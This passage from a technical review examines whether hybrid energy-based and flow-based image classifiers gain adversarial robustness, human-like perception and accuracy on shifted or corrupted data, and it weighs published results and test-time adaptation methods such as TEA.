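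| EB-JDAT: with energy-gap and log p(x) terms | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |

In DAT, the generative loss changes robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In EB-JDAT, the log p(x) term lowers robust accuracy by 0.1 points and raises clean accuracy by 0.5. The energy-gap term adds 1.7 points of robustness, but it works as a consistency penalty and needs no samples from the model. That gain is uncertain because the run with adversarial training alone collapsed at epoch 41 of 100 and so had less time to improve.

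Most of EB-JDAT's lead over published adversarial training is also present before either energy term is added. With adversarial training alone, it reaches 63.0%, compared with 55.5% for LAS-AWP on the same architecture. Something in the training setup other than the energy terms must account for those 7.5 points, and Jiang and colleagues do not identify it.

Without adversarial training, the generative term provides some robustness, as JEM's 40.5% under L2 attacks shows. It seems to add nothing once adversarial training is present. Adversarial training may even help the generative term. Yin and colleagues found that, during the second stage on ImageNet, the gradients of the correct logit with respect to the pixels stayed bounded with the adversarial classification loss but grew by orders of magnitude without it. The paper also proves, building on earlier results, that adversarial training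 limits the size of these gradients, which is why DAT does not need the explicit gradient penalty of its predecessor.

The generative term does improve the images the model can produce, including *counterfactuals*, which show how an input would have to change for the classifier to assign it to another class. An ordinary classifier's gradients produce only noise when used this way. Yin and colleagues pushed CIFAR-10 images towards a target class and compared the results with real images of that class. At about 89% confidence in the target, DAT's counterfactuals had an FID of 25.5 and RATIO's 43.2, and DAT needed half the L2 distance to reach that confidence.

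## Accuracy on shifted inputs

Most distribution shifts happen without an attacker, as when a lens blurs or a hospital stains its tissue slides differently. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, cite evidence that robustness to attacks does not carry over to such shifts, so a hybrid's accuracy on them needs to be tested separately.

### Why modelling the whole input might help

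A classifier can learn a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to recognize blond hair on celebrity photographs that include very few blond men. The network tends to use the person's sex as a cue. Once that cue gives confident, correct answers on most training images, the gradients from those images become small, and training does little to make the network use the hair itself.

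A generative term keeps giving the network a training signal, because the network can always raise the likelihood of an image by modelling more of its content. The hope is that the network then learns features of the whole object and the classifier relies less on a single cue such as texture.

However, the classifier doesn't have to use those features, since a flexible enough network can fit the density without changing any prediction. Maximizing likelihood may even favour the wrong features, because a density over raw pixels depends heavily on relations between neighbouring pixels, which have more to do with texture than shape.

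Li and colleagues tested the hybrid objective on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of certain groups of people act as a shortcut. They used a language model that predicts text one token at a time and placed the label after the comment, so predicting the comment trains p(x) and predicting the label trains p(y|x), with the same weights. Adding the p(x) term changed overall accuracy from 91.4% to 91.7%, and accuracy on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy from 35.7% to 35.4%, so it did not reduce reliance on the shortcut in this test. A fully generative classifier, which models p(x|y), reached 61.4% on that group, but its overall accuracy fell to 79.8%.

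### Eleven models that differ only in α

Chang Ortega and colleagues looked for an effect on images. They trained JEMs with α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, where 0 is an ordinary classifier and 1 a pure density model. With L_D for the average log p(y|x) and L_G for the average log p(x), they maximize

$$\alpha \, \frac{\|\nabla_\theta L_D\|}{\|\nabla_\theta L_G\|} \, L_G + (1-\alpha)\, L_D$$

and treat the ratio as a constant when they differentiate. Suppose the classification gradient has length 0.5 at some step and the generative gradient has length 50. The ratio is 0.01, which shrinks the generative gradient to 0.5. At α = 0.5 the two terms then pull equally hard, and at α = 0.8 the generative one pulls four times as hard.

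In the usual notation, λ at that step is 0.01 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.04, and it changes from step to step. As the network learns the training labels and the classification gradient shrinks, the rescaled generative gradient shrinks with it. The rescaling should also limit the damage from an abnormal sample, since even a very large generative gradient is reduced to the length of the classification gradient.

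In their ImageNet models, a frozen, pretrained autoencoder compresses each photograph into a smaller array, its *latent*, from which a decoder can approximately rebuild the picture. The JEM classifies these latents and runs its SGLD chains on them instead of on pixels. Even so, training each model took up to four or five days on one Nvidia B200 GPU.

Two checks tested whether the autoencoder itself could be the source of any human-like behaviour. An ordinary classifier trained on pixels had essentially the same accuracy as the α = 0 model trained on latents. The frozen autoencoder, with no JEM on top, consistently scored worse than the hybrids.

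These checks show that the encoder is not the whole explanation, but the effect of α may still depend on it. The autoencoder's latents drop some fine detail, so a density over them may give more weight to overall structure than a density over pixels would. Training a JEM on ImageNet pixels would settle the question, but it would take a great deal of compute.

### Human-likeness

The study compares each model with people on six benchmarks.

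| Benchmark | What it compares with people | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | Which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Ratings of how shiny 50 rendered surfaces look | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10H | The spread of labels that people give to each image | 0.8 |
| Distorted images | Which images are classified wrongly | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape against texture | Which cue decides the label when the two conflict | 0.5–0.6 |
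| ClickMe | Which regions of a photograph matter for recognizing the object | 0.3 |

An intermediate α gave the best result in all six comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine of the eleven settings are intermediate. If the best setting were random each time, all six would still be intermediate about 30% of the time. The size of the effects matters more, and it varies. On one of the two similarity tasks, the α = 0.6 model scored 57.5%, below the best discriminative baseline's 58.4%, but it had the highest score on the other.

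With the architecture held fixed, the purely discriminative JEM predicted people's gloss ratings better than the purely generative one. An earlier comparison had seemed to favor generative learning because an unsupervised generative model predicted the ratings better than a supervised ResNet. The α = 0.5 model predicted them better than both of those earlier networks.

#### Distorted images

This benchmark is the closest to a test of distribution shift. It has 17 sets of altered images, including low-contrast, rotated and noisy photographs, silhouettes and sketches, along with the answers of 90 people. The study reports *error consistency*, which measures whether a model and a person are right and wrong on the same images more often than chance would produce:

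$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If two observers each classify 80% of images correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. If this actually happens on 76% of them, κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. For two people, κ is typically about 0.39.

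Hybrid JEMs had higher error consistency than models at either end of the range, but lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, large image generators trained on much more data. Error consistency does not measure accuracy, and even a perfect classifier would have a κ of zero. It would agree with the person on exactly the 80% of images that the person gets right, which is also the expected agreement.

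Chang Ortega and colleagues plot accuracy on the distorted images for each α but give no numerical values. They say only that the hybrids "retain strong generalization under distribution shift", which does not establish that the generative term raises accuracy.

#### Shape and texture

The effect of α is clearest on pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another. *Shape bias* is the share of these pictures labeled by shape rather than texture. It is about 96% for people. Among the JEMs, it rises steadily with α and reaches about 70% in the best hybrids, well above AlexNet and ResNet-50. The α = 1 model is an exception because its classification layer was never trained, so its labels are meaningless.

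The study puts the best α for this benchmark at 0.5 to 0.6, based on how close the model comes to people on shape bias and accuracy together. If shape bias keeps rising with α, accuracy probably falls, and past 0.6 the loss outweighs the gain in shape bias.

Smoothing away the fine detail in a discriminative model's inputs may also achieve the same effect with less compute. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Wolff and colleagues, who found that this smoothing reproduces part of the generative models' advantage in shape bias. The baselines that Chang Ortega and colleagues describe do not include a smoothed-input classifier.

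#### Uncertainty

CIFAR-10H contains more than 511,000 human judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. These are the standard test images, so they involve no distribution shift. The cross-entropy between the human labels and the model's probabilities was best (lowest) at α = 0.8. None of the models had trained on the human labels.

This score penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose 80% of people call an image a cat and 20% a dog. A network that gives the cat 0.99 and the dog 0.01 scores 0.93, while one that gives 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.50. Dividing the first network's logits by 3.3 would produce the second network's probabilities. Temperature scaling might therefore close much of the gap between an ordinary classifier and the hybrids, but the study does not report that comparison.

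#### Refinement at test time

Chang Ortega and colleagues also refined each of the conflicting pictures with up to 20 SGLD steps before classifying it. Refinement increased shape bias in models with α of 0.3 or more and had almost no effect at α = 0. In their example, the texture fades while the outline stays.

This is good evidence that the generative term changes which images the model treats as probable. It makes classification take about 40 times as much computation, and the paper does not report whether it improves accuracy on the distorted photographs.

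#### Images that set models against each other

An earlier comparison with people used the original JEM. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that two networks confidently label differently, for example as a cat and a horse, so at least one network must be wrong. Sixty people then rated how likely each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories was to be present in these images and in a sample of ordinary test images.

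JEM, with 20 refinement steps, predicted the human ratings better than any of the other six models, including a plain Wide ResNet of the same architecture. Its lead came from the ordinary images, although a VGG network pretrained on ImageNet did better on those. On the generated images, JEM did not differ significantly from two adversarially trained networks, so for images far from the training data, adversarial training led to human-like judgements about as well as a density term did.

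### Direct tests of accuracy

Mackowiak and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a hybrid's accuracy on corrupted images, using their ImageNet flow. The test covers 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, each at five strengths. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) divides a model's error on each kind by that of AlexNet, an early network, and averages the results, so that AlexNet scores 100. The relative mCE does the same with the increase in error from clean to corrupted images.

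| Generative weight λ | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE | AUROC for detecting corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/D | 32.7% | 98.5 | 116 | 0.68 |
| 1/(2D) | 28.3% | 92.5 | 119 | 0.74 |
| 1/(8D) | 25.4% | 86.8 | 117 | 0.66 |
| 1/(32D) | 23.8% | 83.1 | 113 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 23.7% | 83.4 | 114 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.6% | 78.2 | 109 | – |

Errors on corrupted images increase as the density gets more weight, apart from a negligible improvement of 0.3 at the smallest weight. The relative score shows no benefit either, so the hybrids start with lower clean accuracy and do not lose less of it under corruption. The exact figures are uncertain because Carmichael and colleagues could not reproduce the hybrids' clean accuracy.

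The flow's density did help detect some corruptions. At λ = 1/(2D), the density separated images with impulse noise from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.985), and the flow's predictions became less certain on corrupted images than the ResNet's did. On snow, however, the density's AUROC was 0.31, which is worse than guessing.

There is less evidence for JEMs. Grathwohl and colleagues tested calibration, out-of-distribution detection and adversarial robustness, but not accuracy on corrupted photographs. Apart from Chang Ortega and colleagues' test on distorted images, no published work seems to measure a JEM's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (the standard corrupted version of CIFAR-10), on benchmarks that change the domain from photographs to drawings, or on data with a known shortcut. There is little evidence for hybrid flows beyond the flight-delay test, which lacked a λ = 0 control.

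Two related methods did improve accuracy on corrupted images, though neither is a hybrid of the kinds discussed here. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) trains a network to model the *nuisance*, the part of the image that the label does not depend on. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, this cut a ResNet-18's error from 43.5% to 37.0%, but it slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reports that its networks beat ordinary, adversarially trained and transformer models on every CIFAR corruption except contrast changes. The energy in this method describes the network's activations as they settle into a stable state and does not define a density over images.

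### Adapting a trained classifier to new data

The energy view of a classifier can also help after ordinary training, when the shifted images have arrived but their labels have not. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TEA*, found that an ordinary classifier tends to make more errors on test sets to which it assigns higher energy. Their method, test-time energy adaptation, lowers that energy:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled test images.
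2. Run SGLD from random noise to draw samples from the density that the classifier's logits define.
3. Update the weights to lower the energy of the test images and raise that of the samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as needed, then classify the test images.

Step 3 is JEM's generative update with test images in place of training images. Without the model's samples, the network could lower the energy of every input. TEA changes only the parameters of the normalization layers, about 1% of the network, which makes the runaway updates that end JEM training less likely.

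The table shows the accuracy of a Wide ResNet at the highest corruption severity and on clean Tiny-ImageNet. It also includes three ways of adapting the same network that take less computation. One recomputes the batch normalization averages and variances on the test data, TENT makes the predictions more confident, and SHOT combines that with training on the network's own predicted labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted | Tiny-ImageNet, clean |
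|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 35.4% | 21.2% | 63.2% |
| New normalization statistics | 79.6% | 60.1% | 27.7% | 45.0% |
| TENT | 81.4% | 63.1% | 26.3% | 39.5% |
| SHOT | 74.8% | 56.5% | 29.1% | 48.0% |
| TEA | 83.3% | 65.1% | 31.7% | 51.7% |

TEA gains 27 points on corrupted CIFAR-10, but 23 of those points come from recomputing the normalization statistics, which requires no sampling or gradients. TEA leads the best competitor on each data set by 1.9 to 2.5 points. Yuan and colleagues report a relative improvement of 4.7% on average. In networks with group normalization, which have no batch statistics to recompute, TEA raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 78.7% to 83.1%, averaged over all severities, compared with 82.0% for SHOT.

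The last column shows how adapting affects accuracy when the inputs have not shifted. Every method in the table lowers accuracy on clean Tiny-ImageNet, and TEA lowers it by 11.5 points. The drop on clean CIFAR-10 is under a point.

TEA is less dependable when the whole style of the images changes. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, Yuan and colleagues trained networks on one style and tested them on the other three. TEA raised average accuracy from 21.9% to 27.6% for the network trained on photographs and from 36.7% to 41.2% for the one trained on paintings, but lowered it from 34.0% to 30.1% for the one trained on cartoons.

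Adaptation also assumes that the new images belong to known classes. TEA lowers the energy of any images it receives, so if it adapts to a batch of unfamiliar objects, a detector that uses the energy score would probably classify them as familiar. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) builds on TEA and still aims to model the test distribution, but emphasizes learning a good energy function over maximizing likelihood.

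Xiao, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Test Sample Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, keep the weights fixed at test time and adapt each test image's features. Their method needs hybrid training. For each training domain, such as photographs or cartoons, it learns a classifier and a separate energy function on the features of a pretrained network. During training, the sampling chains start from the features of images in the other domains, so each energy function learns to move those features towards its own domain. At test time, SGLD moves the new image's features towards each training domain in turn, and the system averages the resulting predictions.

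Sampling tends to lose information about its starting point, so a long chain could turn the features of a house into those of a dog. To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues first compute a summary of the image's likely category, then hold it fixed while sampling changes the features. In one case, the probability of the correct label, "house", rose from 0.02% to 99.7%. The summary comes from a single unlabelled image and is imperfect, and accuracy on PACS paintings began to fall when the chain ran beyond about 80 steps.

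The next table gives accuracy on domains absent from training. PHEME is a set of tweets about news events, labelled as rumour or not.

| Data and network | Before adaptation | 20 steps | 50 steps | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 83.1% |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 86.1% | 87.7% | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Office-Home, ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 72.1% | 72.3% | 68.0% |
| DomainNet, ResNet-50 | 42.9% | 44.7% | 45.0% | – |
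| PHEME, DistilBERT | 75.4% | 76.5% | 76.9% | 75.8% |

Moving the features for fifty steps raises accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points. The gain is modest but consistent, and unlike TENT or TEA, the method works on one image at a time, so it does not need a batch of test data from the new domain. The unadapted model had the same hybrid training, so the comparison isolates the effect of moving the features. Testing whether hybrid training improves the classifier on new domains would require a comparison with a matched network trained without the energy function.
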